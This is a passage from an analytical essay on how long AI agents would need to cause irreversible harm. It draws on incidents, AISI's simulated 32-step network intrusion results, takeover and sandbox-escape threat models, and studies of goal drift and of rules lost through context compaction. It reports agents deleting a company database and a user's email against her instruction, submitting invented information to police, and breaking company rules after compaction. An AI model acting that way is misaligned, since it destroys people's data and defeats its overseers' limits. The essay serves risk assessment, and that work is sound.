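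Nguyen and Fithian raise a more basic problem. Their data include no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect the same relation between human time and difficulty to hold for longer tasks. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult than 30-hour ones, as 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones, time horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons could stop rising while models keep improving.

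### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, and a November update give figures on the work OpenAI's researchers assign to agents. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

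These rates are much lower than METR's curve predicts. On the curve worked out above for Mythos Preview, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 84% of three-hour tasks and 73% of six-hour tasks.

OpenAI's figures also give a rough time horizon if the two bands are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and METR's type of curve is drawn through the two points. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely changes, from about 13 minutes to 16, but these two estimates lie far outside the range of the data and deserve little weight by themselves.

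Naam's criticism concerns the same gap, and he arrives at a similar number. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of research task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. To compare these figures with METR's scale, he used a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The converted estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

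Some of the gap comes from a difference in units. Naam notes that METR expected experts in a field to do its tasks up to ten times faster than its contractors, but adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three or four times. Task selection probably accounts for some of the rest. Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold success rates down even as models got better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's staff assigning more complex tasks over 2026. The standard of success also differs. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

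Whether METR's or OpenAI's results are the better guide to irreversible harm depends on the harm. Deleting an archive or sending a payment has a definite end state, as METR's tasks do, and the deletion doesn't have to satisfy a reviewer. A campaign that involves winning people's trust over several days is more like OpenAI's research tasks, so OpenAI's lower figures are more relevant. Those figures vary widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 58% of analytical tasks, and 25% of tasks that involved writing software for running finished models.

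### How long people leave agents running

There is much less evidence about how long the agents themselves take. METR doesn't publish these times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and how the agent is set up. OpenAI sorts its tasks by how many hours they take humans.

METR limits how long each test run can last and how much text the model can process during it. METR says an evaluation of about a thousand runs should in theory take around a day, which implies that no single run lasts much longer than that. Some newer benchmarks let agents work on one task for 12 hours or more.

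Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers assigned agents longer-running tasks over the first eight months of 2026, though they rarely used them for high-level planning, and the company has also tried out a long-running model internally. Its agents do best at monitoring training runs, which can keep an agent at work for days or weeks, though it spends most of that time waiting. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers spent a median of $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. This spending shows heavy use but not how long each agent worked, since the same amount could pay for one agent working all night or fifty working for a few minutes each.

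Agents at OpenAI still frequently need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. People therefore have a reason to keep runs short, or at least to check on them, and the need for supervision may limit run length more than the models' abilities do.

An agent can also do a lot of work in a short run. At five times human speed, it would finish 40 hours of human work in eight hours, or overnight. A 167-hour task would take it about 33 hours, so if it started on Friday evening, it would finish early on Sunday.

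## How much time and how many actions does irreversible harm take?

Premise 1 is that some irreversible harms take only a limited amount of work and time. Documented cases range from nine seconds to delete a company's database to eight weeks in which most of a group of novices failed to make a harmless virus. Much of the difference comes from how much access the agent starts with. An agent that already has the right password only has to act, while one that starts outside the system first has to get past every obstacle between it and what it could damage.

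Two of the cases, Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, involved ordinary software, not AI agents. They are useful only for showing how fast damage builds up once a program has access to a stock market or to millions of computers.

### Lost data

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it misused an access token with full rights, and a single command deleted the database and its backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds.

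The hosting company, Railway, at first seemed unable to recover any of the data, but Tom's Hardware reported within days that Railway had restored it, apparently in full. The entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists "significant data loss", but its summary is machine-written and dated 27 April, so it probably predates the recovery. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that it effectively halted business for some clients. Restoring the database did not reverse whatever losses those rental firms had in that time.

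Tom's Hardware also reported that Railway had begun applying its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly. With such a delay, a deletion becomes irreversible after two days instead of nine seconds, without any change to the agent. The deletion still takes one command, but anyone who notices in that time can cancel it.

Deleting many files takes little longer than deleting one database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted nearly 50,000 files from a developer's project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The article doesn't mention whether the developer recovered them. One command can delete thousands of files, so the number of files is a poor measure of how many separate decisions the agent made.

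The Swedish television season in TechRadar's headline is a less certain case. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, and that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent "acting independently" was involved. Later the same day, TV4 announced that its inquiry had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes Lindqvist calling the AI explanation untrue, while Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly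 erased by an AI agent* reports that she did not rule AI out.

Nobody disputes that the edit was lost, and it could not be recovered because Mastiff's backup had failed too. The raw footage survived, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, so editors will cut the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Aftonbladet's sources put the lost work at several hundred days. TV4 can afford to remake the season, so the permanent loss is the labour and the original edit. None of these reports gives the time the deletion took, so the case adds no timing data.

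The speed of a deletion depends mostly on permission. An agent with the right to delete needs seconds, while one without it might need hours to obtain it or might never manage to. As far as anyone has reported, these deletions were also mistakes. An agent that misreads its task for nine seconds doesn't need a harmful goal, so the cases support premise 1 but are not evidence for or against premise 3.

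### Released information

Leaks are harder to time because the victim often never learns when a stranger first got a copy. Leaking data can take one command. A hypothetical two-gigabyte customer database would take 160 seconds to upload from an office over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and a file a hundred times larger would take about four and a half hours. The transfer time depends on file size and connection speed, so an agent that thinks faster can't shorten it.

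Publishing the weights of an AI model is a deliberate release of the same kind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. The developer can never withdraw it, and the post calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible when the model has dangerous capabilities.

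False information is easier to repair than a leaked secret. In July 2026, according to Observator News, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website while carrying out test tasks. Nobody can undo the submission, but Anthropic can tell the police that the information is false. Once customers' medical records are circulating, a company can't make them private again by sending a correction.

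### Lost money

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading. The SEC (2013), the US stock-market regulator, found that an automated system had sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is an average of about 1,500 orders a second and a loss of roughly $10 million a minute, although Knight knew the final loss only after it had dealt with the unwanted shares.

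According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the time Knight stopped the orders, it held net positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. The account where the positions built up had a limit of $2 million, which it would have passed in about a second at the average rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. The 45 minutes therefore reflect how long staff took to halt trading, and the losses could have kept growing if they had taken longer.

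The loss was irreversible for Knight but much less so for society, since some other traders got better prices than they would otherwise have had. It was about a third of Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold. An agent would need a trading system like Knight's, or payment rights of a similar size, to lose money at this rate. An agent that can pay one supplier up to $5,000 at a time is limited by its permissions, however long it runs.

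### Damaged networks

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, or about 109,000 for each minute the update was available. A single release caused the harm, and its speed depended on how soon each machine downloaded the file, so computers that were switched off for those 78 minutes were unaffected.

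Withdrawing the update stopped new crashes but did not fix the machines that had already crashed, many of which technicians had to repair by hand. Most were working again within days. By the definitions in the first section, the harm was very widespread but largely reversible, apart from any losses customers suffered in the meantime.

CrowdStrike could do this with a single action because its customers had already installed software that accepted its updates automatically. An agent inside a company like that might be one action away from millions of computers, while an agent on an ordinary office network would have to find its own way into each of them. (Harm that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next is a different case.)

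### An attack with 32 steps

An agent that starts without full access has to do more work to cause harm than one that starts with it. AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test how far models can get in an attack that starts with limited access. The network has about 20 computers in four separate parts, and the attack takes 32 steps, from a foothold in the network to a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

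In April 2026 AISI reported the first complete attack, by Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got halfway on average. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

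The newest results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published in July and updated in August. By then, four publicly released models with private weights had completed the attack, as had Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI whose weights were about to become public.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
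|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (public weights) | July | none | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | none | 16 |
| Kimi K3 (public weights) | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | April, May | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Most capable US models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

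Ten attempts are enough to distinguish the top models from Opus 4.6, which never finished, but not from each other. A result of 6 out of 10 fits a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

AISI limits each attempt by the amount of text the model processes, and its posts don't give the time taken. Digital Today reports that in another AISI test, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a single problem that might take a human expert about 12 hours, which makes it about 70 times faster. At that speed the 20-hour attack would take 17 minutes, and at four times human speed, as assumed earlier, it would take five hours. Either would fit in one run. Price is not much of an obstacle either, since a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

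The simulation is easier than a real attack in ways that affect timing. The agent starts inside the network, which contains a deliberate path to the database. Nobody defends the network, and the attacker is not penalized for setting off alarms. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, says in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a real operation can take an expert weeks or months of guided effort. It adds that a group of autonomous agents recently kept up a real intrusion for several days. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's flagship model succeeded at all of Irregular's simulated network attack tasks but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It completed only 52% of the tasks that involved evading detection, about the same as its predecessor's 51%.

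An attacker who reaches a database still has to copy the data out or delete it to cause irreversible harm, which adds a command and perhaps a few minutes. Almost all of the 20 hours is spent gaining the access PocketOS's agent already had.

### Deaths by biological means

Writers on AI risk often worry about AI helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. The best evidence on how long the laboratory work takes comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions,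 and let a randomly chosen half use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). People attended 37 sessions on average, so the group spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, or roughly 2,500 hours for each person who finished. The researchers had planned on success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

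People who used the models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and did so about six days sooner. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks.

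Software agents can't speed up much of this work. Cells take time to grow, some results come back the next day, and beginners need practice to keep samples uncontaminated. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. An agent would depend on a person or an automated laboratory for every physical step, and would spend most of the eight weeks waiting for them. Its own share might be a few hours of advice over that period, and time horizons are of very little use for assessing a job like that.

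Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying the materials and the laboratory, simplifying some tasks and not asking anyone to join the stages into one procedure. But the trial may understate what is possible now, because the models date from mid-2025 and the participants had had four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues also warn that the results are no guide to the worst case. Skilled people would be much faster, and tools that automate laboratory work could reduce the manual work, but the growing and waiting would still take time. The trial also does not cover deaths by other routes, such as a failure of software that controls life-critical equipment, where an agent might need no laboratory or helper.

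### Lasting loss of human control

Nobody has observed a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, so estimates of how long one would take come from arguments and stories. Carlsmith's figure of six months before any takeover could succeed was only a supposition. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, people discover in late 2027 that an AI system is misaligned, keep using it, and die in 2030. A different assumption about how quickly AI speeds up AI research could move these dates by years. The point of no return would also come sometime before the deaths.

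Stix and colleagues estimate the cost of the damage but not how long it would take. Their highest estimate is about 18,000 times the lowest, so the estimates barely narrow down the size of the harm either.

Researchers have tested some of the abilities such a harm might involve. AISI's published tests include RepliBench, which covers the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself elsewhere, and SandboxEscapeBench, which covers whether agents can break out of the isolated environments where they work. These tests can show whether an agent is able to take a particular step, but not how many steps there are, because nobody has a list. To keep control, AI systems would need electricity, working computers and people or machines to maintain them, and people would keep trying to take control back. Physical work and human opposition would probably limit the pace more than an agent's thinking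 speed. So a single run of a few days looks unlikely to be enough by itself, but that is a judgement, and nobody has evidence precise enough to settle it.

### The times side by side

| Harm | Case | Time | Actions | What limited the speed | Was it undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | PocketOS, 2026 | 9 seconds | 1 command | permission to delete | yes, the hosting company restored the data |
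| Lost data | a developer's files, 2026 | 103 seconds | unknown, for nearly 50,000 files | permission to delete | not reported |
| Lost data | Swedish television season, 2026 (AI's role disputed) | not reported | not reported | not reported | no, but the raw footage survived |
| Released information | two-gigabyte database (invented example) | 160 seconds | 1 transfer | file size and connection | would not be possible |
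| Lost money | Knight Capital, 2012 (no AI) | 45 minutes | over 4 million orders | how soon staff stopped it | no |
| Damaged networks | CrowdStrike, 2024 (no AI) | 78 minutes until withdrawal | 1 release | how soon machines fetched the file | mostly, within days |
| Theft or destruction after an intrusion | AISI's simulated attack | 20 hours for a human expert | 32 steps | difficult steps | simulation only |
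| Deaths by biological means | laboratory trial, 2025 | 8 weeks, and 6% of novices finished | 3 central tasks | growing cells and manual skill | harmless virus |
| Lasting loss of human control | none | unknown | unknown | probably physical work and opposition | unknown |

The fast rows are weaker evidence of irreversible harm than they look. PocketOS, the company in the best-documented deletion by an agent, got its data back. The Swedish edit is gone, but TV4 denies that AI deleted it. Knight's loss was permanent, but no AI agent caused it. Together, the cases show that the damaging act takes seconds or minutes, and that the loss is permanent whenever nobody has kept another copy or can reverse the payment. Many small companies are in that position. News coverage favours dramatic cases, so these times are close to the minimum and don't measure how often agents cause such losses.

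### What a longer horizon adds

Larger harms in the table don't consistently take longer. CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million computers with one action, and Knight lost $460 million in about 45 minutes. Both companies had access that took years to build up. A harm takes longer when there are more obstacles between the agent and the damaging act, so an agent that can get past more of them in one run can cause harms that a weaker agent can't.

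AISI's results allow a rough calculation. Suppose that Ord's original assumption of a constant failure rate holds for steps, so that each one succeeds with the same chance p. An agent then completes n steps with chance pⁿ. A model that completes 32 steps 10% of the time therefore has p = 0.1^(1/32), or 93.1%. At a 30% completion rate p is 96.3%, and at 70% it is 98.9%. Carrying these forward to shorter and longer attacks gives the following chances of success:

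| Steps | Model at 1 of 10 | Model at 3 of 10 | Model at 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| 8 | 56% | 74% | 91% |
| 32 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 64 | 1% | 9% | 49% |
| 128 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 24% |

When a harm takes a single step, such as a deletion by an agent with full access, the difference between the weakest and strongest of these models hardly matters. When it takes 128 steps, the weakest succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the strongest once in four. Better agents therefore add much more danger where many moderately difficult steps used to protect the target than where a single command was always enough.

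The later steps of the attack seem to be harder than the earlier ones, because agents in AISI's data got further before failing than they would if every step were equally hard. With equal steps, a model that finishes 1 time in 10 should complete about 12 steps on average before its first failure, but Kimi K3 averaged 17. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps instead of the expected 18, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5 instead of about 26. Each model had only ten attempts, so these averages are only suggestive. The pattern is clearer for GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

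The distinction matters for premise 1. If agents fail because of a single hard obstacle, then a harm with 200 easy steps may already be within reach, while a harm with five steps, one of them very hard, is not. The number of steps would then be a poor predictor of which harms fit into a run, and the difficulty of the hardest obstacle would be a better one. Mythos Preview's other results are mixed. It succeeded every time at all six of AISI's longest isolated tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours, but its newer version still failed 4 of 10 attempts at the 20-hour attack. Either having to chain steps together caused some of the failures, or the attack contains a step harder than any of the six tasks.

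METR's time horizons give a separate check. On the curve worked out earlier for Mythos Preview, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should complete a 20-hour task 44% of the time. The model's two versions managed 30% and 60%. The agreement is loose, because a 20-hour task lies beyond the range that METR considers reliable. Still, it suggests that a 20-hour attack on an undefended network requires a horizon of about a day. A real operation that takes an expert a month would be far beyond that, and defenders would be trying to shut the attacker out during it.

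The laboratory trial has a different limit, the speed at which cells grow. Doubling agents' time horizon would let them complete more steps per run but would not speed up cell growth.

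## Do agents keep the same goal through a long run?

Premise 3 is that an agent can hold one goal throughout a run long enough to do harm. But a long run usually passes through several contexts, and sometimes through helper agents. The goal can get lost or change at each handover, and an agent can also drift away from a goal that is still in its context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists such drift among the ways agents fail at tasks that take hours.

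### How a goal gets from one context to the next

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction usually starts when the text reaches 90% to 95% of the maximum the model can see. The new context then contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. With the limit set at 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), OpenAI's models averaged between 15 and 28 compactions per run.

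When an agent's context is summarized, the system prompt normally stays unchanged because the harness inserts it again each time. A user's request, a rule in a policy document or a plan in the model's reasoning remains available only if the summary repeats it or the agent can reread it in a file. Helper agents can miss the same kinds of information because each has only what the main agent put in its brief.

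### Agents under pressure to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested four models from 2024 as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. Every stock served either that goal or the competing goal of profit, so each purchase showed which one the agent was following. For 30 rounds of one test, the agent received news stories and emails that argued for the competing goal but never ordered it to switch. In another, it had instructions to pursue the competing goal for a while as a means to its main goal, and had to notice when to switch back.

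The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure, and 60% under pressure, scored 0.2. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Adding a firm reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

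Switching back to the original goal was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs of this kind, even after 64 rounds (about 90,000 tokens) on the temporary goal. Its one notable lapse was in the hardest version, where it scored 0.72 because it failed to sell many of the stocks it had bought earlier. The best agent held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but all four models drifted in at least one setting. When the goal was profit and the prompt lacked the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst, scoring above 0.9.

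Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Padding the context with one repeated token produced much less drift than real work of the same length, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past answers with nonsense sentences, drift rose with the number of sentences, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. When they emptied the context but kept the portfolio and the system prompt, agents no longer drifted more after longer runs.

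If agents copy their own past behaviour, a harmful goal that an agent adopted early and acted on for hours would become more stable. A goal adopted late would have to compete with a long record of ordinary work.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare future frontier models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found no drift beyond minor fluctuations over 30 rounds. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, still drifted.

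The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. The correct goal was still in the context, followed by a long record of an agent ignoring it. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal, and in the longest goal-switching version only GPT-5.1 did.

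How well a model follows the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above a user's messages, is a poor guide to whether it will drift. Menon and colleagues tested this by putting contradictory goals in the two places. The two GPT models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it next most often, although it inherited drift readily. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 mostly obeyed the user, but they had coped better with drift than Qwen3 in several tests.

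In another of their tests, which is closer to the case of a harmful goal, some models kept pursuing a goal after the instruction that set it had been replaced. Each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

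Drift also depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room where agents had to rank insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to rank by medical need. After taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, every newer model except Qwen3 recovered well. Both simulations offer a choice between two clear goals, with only five or ten runs per test. Their 30 to 45 rounds also involve far less work than the week-long tasks that agents reportedly finish now.

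An agent that completes one of METR's 16-hour tasks must have kept its assigned goal or returned to it, so its success rate on these tasks is a lower bound on how often it does so. The rate does not indicate how long an agent would keep a goal that nobody assigned.

### Summaries keep the task and lose its conditions

Salle and colleagues tested whether compaction harms long work, using tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, did not meaningfully change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when the limit was 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it was 260,000 or more. The better models evidently keep track of the task through many summaries. Salle and colleagues warn that this is easy on such benchmarks because the objective never changes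 and the agent can reread its own work on disk.

The rules attached to the task were preserved less well. Agents rebuilding a program had three rules against cheating: they could not copy the original or use the internet, and they had to write their own implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If each compaction removed a third of the remaining rules at random, fewer than 2% would be left after ten, but about a third remained. Either a rule that survives the first summary usually survives later ones, or some models keep nearly all the rules. Salle and colleagues do report large differences between models.

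In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) offers an explanation for losses like these. A method that ignores what kind of text it is shortening condenses a safety rule as heavily as everything around it.

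In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw lost an instruction. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, and the agent began deleting her email. Leftover instructions to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue had earlier removed all the ones she could find in the agent's files but wasn't sure whether she had missed some, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

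Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then asked the agent to continue without authorising any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

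Wang and colleagues also inserted such instructions into long conversations, research sessions and tool-using work. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them. Most of the summarizing models had public weights, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini also gave inconsistent results, keeping 98% in its best case and 6.7% in its worst.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether compacting an agent's context makes it break the kind of rules a company might set. In one scenario, a rule forbids emailing anyone outside the company, and later someone asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Seven models each faced nine such scenarios three times. No model broke the rule when it was in the context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of sessions. Three AI judges then checked whether the rule had survived in 81 compacted sessions. Agents broke it in 40% of the sessions where it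 had been lost and in none where it had survived. Violations rose to 78% after four rounds of compaction.

The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of sessions with summaries by GLM-5.1, and in 33% to 93% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.1 broke them in 53% of sessions when it worked from a DeepSeek summary. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, but did not raise it when the rule was in the system prompt.

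Chen's sessions were simulations with very short summaries, and each ended with a request for exactly the forbidden action, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Models given no rule took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions. An agent that loses a rule therefore mostly does what it would have done without one, which in most of these tasks was an ordinary helpful action that one company happened to forbid.

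Models can also become less likely to obey a prohibition that is still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models on eight formatting rules over a growing debugging conversation, with long descriptions of extra tools added to the context. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Two of the other three models with detailed data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 obeyed nearly all the rules throughout. Gamage has not tested whether compliance with prohibitions that have real consequences falls as quickly.

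### Systematic and random errors

The most serious evidence against premise 3 comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving in ways that serve no goal at all. To measure this, they give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

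Bias is the part of an agent's error that is the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose two coding agents get the same score, each failing three of ten checks on every attempt. The first always fails the same three, so its errors are all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second fails a random three each time, so it fails any given check 30% of the time. Its error on that check is 0.3, of which 0.3² = 0.09 is bias and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.21 / 0.3 = 70%.

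Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Hard tasks take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent by this measure, though about equally accurate. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models'. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

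In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Incoherence rose as the steps accumulated. Making the models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

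Their main measure, however, compares separate attempts at a task, so it measures consistency across runs. If two eight-hour runs each followed a different bad plan steadily from beginning to end, the measure would record high variance even though each run was internally consistent. If a model adopted a harmful plan once in a thousand runs and then carried it through, that would also register mostly as variance. The argument about long runs allows for this kind of inconsistency between runs.

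The experiment with the mathematical function is more relevant to premise 3 because it follows errors as they build up within a single sequence of steps. Hägele and colleagues also make the relevant general point that random errors accumulate unless something corrects them, and that an agent often can't undo its actions in the real world. They also found that correction helps. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to their number, and allowing more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An agent can't average many attempts at an irreversible action such as deleting a database, but it can check its plan before each step, and a coding agent can run tests. Agents that complete day-long tasks must be correcting many of their errors.

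Every scored task had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives fitted those tasks well. They did not study open-ended goals, and they worry that bias would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. The measure is the share of a model's errors that are random, so it can rise even when a new model makes far fewer mistakes than its predecessor.

### Drift can end a harm or start one

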